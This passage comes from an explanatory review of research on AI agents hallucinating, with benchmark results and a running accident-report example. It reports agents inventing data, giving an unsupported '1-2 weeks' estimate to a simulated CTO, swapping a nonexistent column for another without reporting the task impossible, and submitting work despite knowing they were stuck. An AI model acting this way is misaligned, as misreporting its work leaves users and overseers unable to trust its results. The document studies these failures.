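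This happened for almost every combination of model and wording. Invented edges had also explained few of the original wrong verdicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini (low), but accounted for a much larger share of the new ones. This is good evidence that invented edges cause errors, but weaker evidence about (6,7) in particular, because the selection favours graphs that any of several extra edges would make impossible. Renumbering the vertices of the same graphs would separate the two effects.

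The researchers also gave every problem a second wording, in which eight people from Alice to Heather are going to a party and nobody wants to wear the same colour shirt as a friend. With this wording, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate on colourable problems rose from over 10% to over 20%, and several other models also did worse, but Grok 3 Mini (low) did better. The most common invented friendship was between George and Heather, the last two people in alphabetical order. In problems with twelve vertices, the most common invented edge was (10,11), which is Kathy and Larry in the friendship wording.

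Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that models may confuse items late in an order with one another. But their sample prompts list the edges in order, so (6,7) is also the edge one would expect at the end of the list. The experiments don't show whether the high numbers or the position in the list matters. More broadly, the researchers suggest that models don't properly separate what the prompt contains from what they have written themselves.

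### When a familiar problem replaces the one in the prompt

A model may also recognise a well-known problem and answer that instead of the one it was given. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 158 simple text problems in Chinese and changed a key condition in each. In one, two cars start 300 km apart, drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 86.5% on the original problems to 22.7% on the altered ones, and OpenAI o1's fell from 86.1% to 29.9%.

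A model might treat the change as a typing error and answer the question the user probably meant. To check this, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were correct and should be read literally. This raised o1's score on the altered problems to 41.0%, but DeepSeek-R1's only to 26.3%. So treating the change as a typing error may explain some of o1's errors but few of DeepSeek-R1's. About a fifth of the text problems had no solution, which makes them difficult for a different reason.

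*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop for eleven models tested on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. One of its error categories covers steps that invent or distort a clue, much as models invented edges in the colouring task.

Neither result proves that memory of the original is responsible, since the altered problems could be harder. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested both explanations with 30 riddles and altered versions that have a plain answer. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick to explain. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A hundred people scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones, so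 the altered riddles aren't harder in themselves. When the models got an altered riddle wrong, they had looked for a trick in 90.8% of cases.

The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is what one would expect if the remembered answer gets in the way. The results for individual models are less tidy:

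| Model | Real riddles remembered almost word for word | Correct on real riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but did far better on the altered versions. Evidently, a model can memorize a riddle and still read an altered version correctly.

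Fascendini and colleagues ran all the models without extended reasoning and asked for a one-sentence explanation, so the models had little chance to notice the change. More reasoning might help, though it did little for the older models that Yan and colleagues tested. On their altered problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1% with long reasoning and 26.8% without it.

The familiar answer can also come from everyday advice. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions about getting to a nearby car wash, where the usual advice to walk a short distance fails because the car has to get there too. Models averaged 40% on questions of this type. They presumably know that a car wash requires a car, so this looks like another failure to use known facts in context. The accident rate without contractors is similar, because the agent has to change the usual calculation to meet a small condition.

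*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) offers a possible reason why models miss such conditions. Models most often start building a solution before working out what the problem involves, whereas in successful traces they identify the relevant features and constraints first. This is only a correlation, and easier problems might produce both better traces and better answers.

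Familiarity doesn't explain the invented edges very well. The graphs were random, so none had a famous version to recall. And a general habit of linking neighbouring numbers would produce (0,1) as often as (6,7).

### When details get lost in long text

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use 8,000 tokens, the short chunks of text that models process, to reason about a colouring prompt of only a few hundred. By the time it needed to check an edge, it might have written several pages since reading the list of edges. Long runs can also make an agent lose track of its aim, but here the model misses a detail within a single answer.

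*RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) tested whether reasoning makes it harder for a model to copy a detail from the prompt. It gave small open models a long table of numbered keys, each with a random string as its value. The prompt either named the key to look up or gave a maths problem whose answer was the key. With prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right value 80.6% of the time when the prompt named the key, but only 27.1% when it had to solve the problem first. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode on, fell from 72.9% to 53.4%.

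Maths mistakes don't account for most of this drop. The researchers took cases where the model had solved the problem correctly, interrupted it as it began to look up the value, and supplied the right key and the exact start of the table entry. Llama still copied the value correctly only 40.7% of the time. In one case, Qwen3-8B correctly worked out that the key was 2880 but invented a value, and it invented the same value again when given the extra help.

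Whitecross and Rahimi think that the text a model writes while reasoning interferes with copying. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote less when it had to do the maths and still did worse. Training two of the models to quote the prompt exactly while reasoning helped a great deal. On shorter prompts, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on lookups after maths rose from 23.0% to 97.6%, although the training included similar tasks.

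There is also some evidence from inside the models. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, measured how strongly each part of the earlier text influenced what open reasoning models wrote next. They compared correct and wrong attempts at the same problem, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. In the early layers, which process the text first, the models kept drawing on the question and several earlier steps during correct attempts, but mostly on the current step and the ones next to it during wrong attempts.

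Xu and colleagues then raised the models' attention to the question or earlier reasoning whenever it fell below a set level, without retraining the models. Accuracy improved for every model they tested. But their method also carried information from each step to the next in the later layers, so the improvement may not come only from more attention to the question. They also didn't count invented details, so the link to the colouring errors is indirect.

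Longer prompts can also lower accuracy, even when the underlying problem stays the same. In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used graphs with 80 vertices and 200 edges and lengthened the prompts by giving the vertices longer names. In one task, each vertex had a weight and the model had to find the three connected vertices with the highest total. DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% with prompts of 4,000 tokens but 22% with 64,000. In a separate analysis of wrong answers, misremembering the graph made up more than 21% of Qwen3-32B's errors on two of the three kinds of task. Mistakes in carrying out the chosen method were more common, so misreading the problem explained only some of the errors.

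The copying experiments resemble the invented edges more than the altered puzzles do. In both the experiments and the invented edges, the model needs an exact detail from the prompt but writes a plausible substitute. Neither the experiments nor the puzzles explain why the substitute so often involves the highest numbers.

### How far newer models have improved

No one seems to have repeated the search for invented edges on models from 2026. The riddle results suggest that progress is uneven. Accuracy on altered riddles rose from 47.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 86.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.4 did no better than the older GPT-4.1. All of these scores come from tests without extended reasoning, so they may understate what the models can do in an agent.

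*GraphNIAH* (October 2026) tests how well models, including newer ones, reason about graphs in very long prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 38%, 44% and 40% with prompts of 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. The margins of error are wide, but the scores show no collapse like DeepSeek-R1's at a much shorter length. Accuracy still fell on harder questions. As question depth rose from 4 to 32, Luna's accuracy dropped from 66% to 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 71% to 52%. Across graphs of different sizes, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 77.0% and Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 54.5%.

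The scores show that newer models still often fail when they have all the information they need. However, these tests used a low reasoning setting, and higher settings cut errors sharply in the colouring experiments. The scores also don't show how many wrong answers came from misreading the graph and how many from later mistakes.

Unlike the models in most of these tests, agents can run code instead of keeping track of every detail in their reasoning. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues asked models to count the vertices within a given number of steps of a starting point. On the largest graphs, GPT-5 mini solved 26.7% of these problems in at least one of several attempts, but 100% when it could write and run a program. Code helps less when the agent has misread the request. If it overlooks the instruction to leave out contractors, its program will count them too.

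## Tasks that are incomplete or impossible

The request for an accident rate without contractors included everything the agent needed to know, but many requests don't. The user may leave out a detail or use a word with several meanings, and sometimes the task requires a tool the agent doesn't have or an object that doesn't exist. A good agent would look for what is missing, ask for it, or report that it can't finish. Agents often make something up instead, which lets the work continue.

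### How a blank becomes a fact

Suppose the safety manager asks for a report on Northgate's serious accidents in 2025. The files list all 31 accidents and how many days off work each one caused, but nothing defines "serious". The agent needs a cut-off to filter the list, so it writes in its notes that it will assume "serious" means more than seven days off work. This guess is reasonable, and so far the agent has labelled it as an assumption.

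The agent then runs the filter and saves the nine matching accidents in a file called "serious accidents". Several steps later, it opens that file to write the report. The file contains no record of the guess, and the agent writes that Northgate had nine serious accidents in 2025. The manager meant accidents that put someone in hospital, but has no reason to doubt the number.

Once the agent believes the cut-off is real, it uses it as it would a rule from the manager. Further observations are unlikely to correct this belief, because the filter works and nothing in the files contradicts the cut-off.

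Zhang and colleagues describe a cruder case from their simulated workplace. An agent needed information from coworkers but couldn't use the chat program, so it decided to "proceed by making assumptions for common roles and salaries" and to fill a spreadsheet with placeholder data.

In the "1-2 weeks" case, the agent had to ask Sarah Johnson, the company's simulated chief technology officer, to approve taking some code repositories offline for a security audit. She asked how long they would be offline and whether this would disrupt current work. The agent had no information about either, but it told her that the inspection would take about one to two weeks and would affect development. A real manager might well have based the decision on that answer. The agent could have told her that it didn't know, or asked the person who gave it the task.

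### Freezing the agent before it decides

Cases like this are hard to study because two runs of the same task soon diverge, and the second may never reach the same problem. For MIRAGE-Bench, Zhang and colleagues ran agents in six simulated environments until a problem became visible, then saved a snapshot of the agent's full context, including the task, the history and the latest observation. They gave each model they tested the same snapshots and had it write only the next step. They kept only snapshots with enough evidence for a correct decision. For some of them, they used o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to write variants, such as new questions from coworkers that the agent couldn't answer.

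The snapshots cover six "risk settings". Three concern this section directly: questions outside the agent's knowledge, goals that can't be reached, and instructions that are incomplete or misleading. The others are pages that don't change as expected (as in the Mike and Mark case), histories with repeated or failed actions, and pop-ups.

o4-mini also acted as the judge. It read the model's stated reasoning and its action, then gave 2 points for a faithful response, 0 for a hallucinated one and 1 for anything in between, such as searching on for a field that doesn't exist. The hallucination rate is the share of snapshots that scored 0:

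| Setting | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question outside its knowledge | 49.6% | 32.3% | 32.8% | 37.1% |
| Unachievable goal | 65.0% | 59.3% | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Ill-specified instruction | 39.1% | 34.8% | 34.1% | 20.3% |
| Page doesn't change as expected | 56.4% | 38.5% | 26.9% | 20.5% |
| History with repeated actions | 43.8% | 34.5% | 33.3% | 32.5% |
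| History with failed actions | 37.7% | 31.1% | 32.5% | 18.5% |
| Pop-ups | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 15.0% |
| All settings | 43.3% | 33.9% | 30.8% | 29.0% |

Ten of the 13 models in the results did worst on tasks with unachievable goals. In one of these tasks, the agent had to sort a list of incidents by a column called "Company eye", a name that a program had generated at random. An agent running on GPT-4o opened the list of available columns, which had no such entry, and selected "Company" instead. It had a command for reporting that a task was impossible, but didn't use it.

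The rates don't show how often agents hallucinate in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately chose moments when hallucination was likely. The judge's scores matched those of human reviewers 75.6% of the time on a sample of 160 responses, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. The rate for unanswerable questions includes agents that never noticed the colleague's reply, as well as those that invented an answer. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

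### Household tasks that don't fit the house

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, created a mismatch between a task and its surroundings in a more controlled way. They gave language models the job of planning for a household robot. Each model received an instruction and a list of the objects in the scene, and had to state the goals for the robot, such as "the book is on the shelf". Starting from tasks in two existing simulators, the researchers made 2,574 altered prompts of four kinds:

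- **Distractor.** The instruction mentions an object that isn't there. For example, the robot must put books on a shelf without bumping into the printer, but there is no printer.
- **Removed object.** Something the task needs is missing from the scene, such as the books the robot has to pack into a carton.
- **Synonym.** The scene lists a "pail", while the instruction mentions a bucket.
- **Contradiction.** The researchers replace the whole scene with an unrelated one, so nothing the task needs is there.

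They then measured what share of the objects in each model's answers didn't exist in the scene. These are some of the results from VirtualHome, the harder of the two simulators:

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Distractor | 2.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Removed object | 7.6% | 16.6% | 2.2% | 22.8% |
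| Synonym | 22.6% | 31.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Contradiction | 36.8% | 14.4% | 6.0% | 37.6% |

Some of these count as hallucinations only in a technical sense. A model that writes "bucket" for "pail" has identified the right object but used a name that the robot's software won't recognise. The contradiction results are more serious, because the right answer was to set no goals. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model that sometimes refused explicitly.

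Pointing out the error only partly solved the problem. The researchers told three small models which objects in their answers didn't exist and asked them to try again. On the contradiction prompts, the share of invented objects fell from 38.5% to 17.2% for Llama 3 8B, but only from 52.6% to 38.2% for Gemma 2 9B.

A model can also produce a bad plan without inventing objects. When a task called for a washing machine that wasn't there, one model turned on the shower. Another, asked to pick up a cat and stroke it, correctly noted that there was no cat, then set the goal of picking up a pair of trousers. Neither counts as a hallucination under this measure, since the shower and trousers were in the scene. But both models replaced the user's goal with one they could achieve, much like the agent that sorted by "Company".

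### Missing tools and invented parameters

An agent can use only the tools its developers have connected. If it needs another, it may call one that doesn't exist, much as the small model in the first section tried to type into search boxes that weren't on the page. It may also call a real tool but invent one of the parameters, which are the values the tool needs. An invented parameter is often harder to notice, because a call to a missing tool normally returns an error, but a booking tool will accept any valid date for the flight to Sydney, whether or not the user chose it.

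Agents may often invent parameters when a task lacks necessary details. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on programming and database tasks with such gaps, and used a language model to classify the failures. On the database tasks, 73–93% of the tool failures by OpenAI's models involved the right tool with the wrong parameters.

Better reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce hallucination. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that models hallucinated tools more often after reinforcement learning on tasks that involve tools. The same happened after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, so the models can't simply have picked up a habit of calling tools. Models also hallucinated tools more often after training on other models' reasoning, and when their reasoning mode was on.

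Results from other tests are mixed. In *HEAL*, turning on reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its share of invented objects on the VirtualHome contradiction prompts from 18.4% to 36.0%, but lowered it on the synonym prompts from 12.7% to 5.7%. In MIRAGE-Bench, DeepSeek's reasoning model hallucinated on 5.3% of the ill-specified instructions, compared with 41.5% for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. But the reasoning model did worse on questions outside its knowledge, at 42.8% compared with 26.6%. Both DeepSeek results leave out some snapshots that were too long for the models. A reasoning model may be better both at spotting a flaw in its instructions and at finding a way to carry on despite it, though none of these experiments tests that explanation.

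### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Sometimes the user supplies the missing detail, but only after the model has guessed. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into small pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, a school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The simulated user starts by asking how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and mentions the melting last.

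A model that answers just before it gets the last piece of the problem will probably say three hours, which is right only if no snowballs melt. Once it learns that Jay loses eight an hour, and so gains only 12, it should start again and get five hours. But its earlier answer is still in the conversation, and it may patch that answer instead of solving the problem again.

The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and maths, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores were on average 39% lower when models received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. GPT-4.1 dropped from 96.6 to 72.6 on programming and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Rewording the instructions doesn't explain the drop, because models that received all the pieces in one message kept about 95% of their original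 score.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared each model's good runs with its bad ones. The score at the 90th percentile fell by only 16% when the instructions came in pieces, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. So the models could often still do the task, but their results varied much more from run to run. The researchers attribute this to models answering too early, filling the gaps with assumptions and then relying too heavily on their earlier answers. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. They wrote longer replies, which tended to contain more assumptions.

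The best evidence that early answers cause harm comes from a follow-up with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. At the end of each conversation, the user repeated every piece in a single message and the model tried once more. GPT-4o scored 76.6, up from 59.1 without the reminder, but it had scored 90.9 when it received the same pieces at the start. It had all the information in one place both times, but the reminder came after a conversation that included its own wrong attempts.

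These tests used chatbots, and the simulated user never revealed more than one piece of the instruction at a time, which is stricter than most real conversations. Yet in a smaller experiment with the same two models, splitting an instruction into just two pieces made them less reliable. Agents may be more exposed to this problem because they can also discover missing details halfway through a job, after building something on a guess.

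### Whether agents ask, and whether it helps

An agent that asks for missing details first doesn't have to recover from a bad guess. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents know when to ask. They had GPT-4o write vaguer versions of 500 reports of problems in real software. Agents received either the full or the vague version of a report, and could question a simulated user who knew the full one.

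Agents given no instructions about asking questions almost never asked any. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the vague reports when told only that it could ask if anything was unclear. That fell to 18% when it was told that asking was critical to success, and it asked unnecessarily about just 3% of the complete reports. Other models responded less well. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instructions, while Llama 3.1 70B, given the strongest instruction, asked about 94% of the vague reports and 93% of the complete ones. Only questions in the first three turns counted, so an agent that explored the code for longer before asking would count as not having asked.

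When the researchers required agents to ask questions, the agents solved up to 74% more of the vague reports than they did without asking, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full versions.

In many tasks, however, the gap isn't visible at the start. Trinh and colleagues built 300 tasks with three to five gaps each, most of which an agent could find only by starting work. One database task asks for the number of "quick" pit stops in motor racing without defining quick. Another asks for statistics about schools in northern California but names schools in the south. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about only 11% of the gaps when it could read the task but not the database, compared with 61% when it could explore the database.

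Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the details, but 39.3% when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%, and asked about only 23% of the missing details. On the programming tasks, none of the four models solved more than 10% when they had to ask.

These drops partly reflect how strict the test is, because an agent must close every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 80% chance of asking about each gap would close all four gaps in a task only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The models also failed in different ways. OpenAI's models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing a gap, while Opus 4.6 often noticed one. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, Opus acknowledged in its reasoning trace that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

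Newer models still depend heavily on getting the missing details. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks from freelance software jobs for which clients had paid at least $4,000. The agent can first ask a simulated client unlimited questions, then writes the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered software that passed every test in 6% of the tasks without asking questions, 49% after asking and 75% when it received the full requirements at the start. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 67% after asking.

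The 6% doesn't measure how many guesses were right. The tests rely on a specific way of starting the program and a specific output format, which are among the details the agent has to ask about. A sensible program with the wrong output format would fail. The instructions also told agents to ask, so the results don't show whether they would have asked unprompted.

Agents can also get requirements wrong after the client has explained them. Li and colleagues later quizzed each agent about the client's requirements. Depending on the model, agents answered incorrectly on 2.8–6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained, either contradicting the requirement or giving no real answer.

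### When filling a blank is what the user wants

Agents should sometimes make assumptions. People leave out details because they don't care about them or expect a competent assistant to know the usual practice. A manager who asks for a chart doesn't want a question about the colour of the bars. Many of these tests are also biased against guessing. Trinh and colleagues, for example, kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking.

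Guessing and exploring work better on less carefully selected tasks. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from software problem reports without checking that each detail was essential. Their agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%, so it still solved more than half as many problems as before without asking anyone. An agent can sometimes find the missing detail itself. The Claude Sonnet models in *Ambig-SWE* explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there.

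The seven-day cut-off for serious accidents was a legitimate assumption while the agent treated it as one. If the agent had stated in the report that it took "serious" to mean more than seven days off work, and that the manager hadn't specified this, the manager could have quickly corrected it. The assumption became a hallucination when the agent presented the number as a finding about Northgate. A guess based on something like a definition of "serious" in last year's report would be better grounded, though the agent should still mention where it came from. "1-2 weeks" was a hallucination from the start because it had no support and came with no warning.

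Asking is worthwhile when **p × L > q**, where p is the chance that the agent's assumption is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and q is the loss from asking. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the manager has a different cut-off in mind, redoing the report would take two hours, and a question would take five minutes of the manager's time. The expected loss from guessing silently is 48 minutes, so the agent should ask. If the agent states the assumption at the top of a first draft, a mistake might take only ten minutes to fix. The expected loss is then four minutes, and carrying on is slightly better than asking. For an irreversible action, such as deleting records or sending someone a password, L may be so large that even a small doubt justifies a question.

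The hard part for an agent is estimating p. Llama 3.1 70B asked about complete reports almost as often as about vague ones, which suggests it could barely distinguish them. Training may partly explain this. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter open model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. The model also received a bonus based on the share of gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks.

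Asking more questions doesn't always help an agent solve more problems. In *Asking What Matters*, a small model trained to ask useful questions that users can answer asked an average of 3.0 per problem, and the agent solved 36.8% of the problems. When GPT-5 asked the questions, it averaged 5.1 per problem, and the agent solved 35.6%. The agent solved 22.4% with no questions and 41.6% with the full report.

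The researchers also argue that questions users can't answer do harm, because they clutter the context. Their evidence here is weaker. When they removed the reward for answerable questions from the training, the agent's success rate fell to 24.4%, which is still slightly above the rate with no questions. The share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, which seems too small a change to explain the whole drop.

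*CONTRA* (2026) uses a stricter filter and keeps a question only if the answer would change what the program does. On programming problems with missing requirements, it found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code and OpenHands, two widely used coding agents, when all three ran on the same model. It also struck a better balance between asking too few questions and too many.

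## Invented steps and causal links

Suppose the safety manager has answered the agent's questions and supplied Northgate's missing 2024 rate, 4.4 accidents per 100 workers. The agent understands that it has to explain why the rate fell to 3.1 in 2025, and nobody at the company knows more than the files contain. The agent can still invent an explanation, because the files don't specify what steps to take or what caused what, so it has to decide both itself.

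### Plans with missing, extra or misplaced steps

A sensible plan would be to compare the two rates, list everything that changed between the years, check each change against the accident records, and then write the report. Lin and colleagues describe three ways an agent can get such a plan wrong.

The agent can skip a step and go straight from listing the changes to writing the report. It then has several possible causes, but it hasn't tested any of them. It has to give a reason in the report, so it picks one, probably the training course.

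An agent can add an irrelevant step, such as comparing Northgate with the industry average when nobody asked for that. If the files contain no industry average, the agent may make one up to complete the step.

The agent can also put the parts in the wrong order. For example, it writes in its summary that the course reduced hand injuries and plans to sort the accidents by type of injury afterwards, so the summary relies on a count that nobody has done yet.

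One can write the requirement down. Let F be the information available at the start, Nᵢ what step i needs and Rᵢ what it produces. The plan works only if, for every step,

**Nᵢ ⊆ F ∪ R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rᵢ₋₁**

Each step should use only the starting information and the results of earlier steps. When an input is missing, an ordinary program usually stops with an error, but a language model can fill in a plausible value and continue, which turns a planning mistake into a hallucination.

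Lin and colleagues classify these errors but don't measure them. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about omitted steps. The researchers had language models diagnose faults in cloud systems, where many small programs called services depend on one another. Each model had to name the faulty part and trace the path along which the fault had spread. The agents could look up the connections with tools, but in the ordinary agent loop Qwen3-4B did so in only 23.4% of its runs, while the other models averaged about 94.5%. On the simpler of two systems, Qwen3-4B's top three answers included a path that followed real connections 2% of the time. This rose to 24% when the researchers put a full map of the connections in the prompt.

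Skipping the lookup probably led the model to invent paths. But looking things up wasn't enough, since the other agents' scores ranged from 22% to 73%.

### Taking sequence or correlation for cause

Northgate's accident rate fell by 1.3 after the training course in January 2025. Suppose the rate at Southgate, which had no course, fell by 1.2 over the same period, from 4.2 to 3.0. If the two rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the course lowered Northgate's rate by only about 0.1. An agent that never compares the factories will credit the course with the full 1.3.

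Correlations can mislead in a similar way. Say that 582 of the 600 Northgate workers who took the course had no accident in 2025. That sounds impressive until one learns that the same is true of 388 of the 400 who didn't take it. Psychologists measure the difference with a quantity called ΔP:

**ΔP = P(outcome | cause present) − P(outcome | cause absent)**

Here the difference is 582/600 − 388/400 = 0.97 − 0.97 = 0, so these numbers give no reason to think that the course helped. People shown data like these often see a cause anyway. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) adapts the psychologists' test to language models, and the earlier work it reviews is discouraging. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (Joshi, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) found that models infer causes from descriptions of when and where things happened, but do badly with counterfactuals,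 meaning information about what would have happened otherwise. This weakness is close to the mistake about the course.

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on abstract variables instead of familiar subject matter. For example, A and B might each be correlated with C but not with each other. If nothing outside the three variables matters, C must be an effect of both. Models did little better than chance on such problems. The models in both studies are now old, and abstract puzzles differ from office work, so neither result gives an error rate for a current agent.

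Familiar subjects can make a test too easy, however. A model may say that safety training reduces accidents because it has often read so, without considering the data. *CausalFlip* (2026) tries to prevent this with pairs of similar-looking questions that have different answers. A model that learns one question of a pair by its wording will get the other one wrong. The questions use three structures, each of which could occur at Northgate:

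- **Confounder.** New machinery reduces both noise and accidents. The two fall together, but quieter rooms didn't prevent the accidents.
- **Chain.** New machinery reduces lifting, which reduces back injuries.
- **Collider.** Head office visits a factory after either a serious accident or a failed audit. Among the visited factories, those without a serious accident must have failed an audit, so the two can look related even if they have nothing to do with each other.

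### Reversing cause and effect

Suppose the departments with the most safety inspections also have the most accidents. An agent could conclude that inspections cause accidents by distracting people, when the company actually sends inspectors where accidents have happened. The correlation would be the same either way, so the agent would have to check the dates to find out which came first.

The order in which a text presents events may also lead a model to the wrong answer. In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality* (2025), some models did much worse when a text named the effect before the cause, especially if no word such as "because" marked the link. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models learn the order in which people usually describe causes, and then tend to misread unfamiliar texts that describe events out of order. This explanation is plausible but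 not conclusive, since the training text also contains many sentences that begin with the effect. Accident reports may be difficult for models because they often begin with the injury and work backwards.

A sound causal claim also requires asking what would have happened without the supposed cause. *TempoBench* (2025) tests this with small simulated machines whose rules the researchers know, so they can prove which earlier input caused an output. Models generally simulated the machine step by step instead of reasoning about the counterfactual. Training open models on these problems improved their results on causal tests, which suggests that the weakness comes at least partly from their training.

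### Agents that diagnose faults

Diagnosing a software fault is much like explaining Northgate's accident rate, because the agent has to work back from a symptom to a cause. But with software, researchers can introduce the fault themselves, so they know the correct diagnosis.

Riddell and colleagues gave six open models the alerts from a single fault and asked for up to three explanations. On the simpler system, the best model, Qwen3-32B, included the correct location and type of fault in its explanations 36% of the time. The best result on the harder system was about 9%. Random guessing would score 6% on the simpler system and 0.4% on the harder one.

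GPT-5 then searched 3,073 of the reasoning traces for 16 kinds of failure and found about five kinds in the average trace. The most common group included invented evidence, weak evidence, causal claims unsupported by the data, and causes that came after their effects. Settling on one explanation too early, which the researchers call anchoring, was among the failures most closely associated with wrong answers. Traces with anchoring were at least 15 percentage points less likely to include a correct diagnosis, and at least 45% less likely in relative terms. A difficult fault could lead to both anchoring and a wrong answer, so this doesn't show how many diagnoses the agents would have got right without anchoring.

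Surprisingly, traces with weak evidence were more likely to include a correct diagnosis. The task required three explanations, and models that were confident in one often used weak evidence to support the other two. A trace could therefore contain a correct first explanation and a poorly supported second one. A manager who asks an agent for "the three main causes" of a fall in accidents may get an invented third cause for the same reason.

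More data could also make the models less accurate. They usually traced the path of the fault better when the researchers left out the records of which services had called which. When given those records, models often concentrated on the calls and ignored other connections, such as two services running on the same computer.

These models were small or fairly old. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) tested newer ones on databases in *DataTrace*, and also checked whether an agent had looked at the evidence for its answer. They put a fault into a working system and recorded how it spread. In one example, a company's daily revenue appears as $124 million instead of $127 million because the system converted payments with the previous day's exchange rates. The evidence is the three tables on the fault's path, which contain the exchange rates, the payments and the revenue. A correct diagnosis counts as supported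 if the agent inspected at least half of the items on the path, so an agent that opened only one of the three tables and named the exchange rates would be correct but lack enough support.

Each model made 128 attempts, two on each of 64 tasks:

| Model | Correct cause | Correct and supported | Share of correct answers without enough support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 58.6% | 14.8% |
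| Kimi K3 | 64.1% | 53.1% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3% | 52.3% | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.2% | 39.8% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 34.4% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 30.5% | 23.4% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 16.4% | 16.0% |

The better models found far more of the causes, but their correct answers lacked support almost as often as those of the weaker models. All 75 unsupported correct answers came from tasks with an explicit failure, such as an error message or failed test. When the system produced a wrong number without any error, as in the revenue example, all 105 correct diagnoses had enough support. In an earlier trial with renamed columns, the error message named the column, and GPT-5 could apparently take the answer from it. GPT-5 found the cause every time, but 92% of its diagnoses lacked support.

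A human engineer might do the same, and an error message is some evidence. The scoring also recognises only one path to each cause, and in 7 of the 64 tasks an agent could take a reasonable shorter path and still fall below the threshold. So Kwok and colleagues may count some sound diagnoses as unsupported. On the other hand, opening a table doesn't prove that the agent used what was in it.

They also trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewarding it for inspecting the relevant evidence as well as for answering correctly. Its unsupported share fell from 16.3% to 5.4%, and its accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%. This suggests that inspecting the evidence helps agents find the cause, though the training also rewarded correct answers directly.

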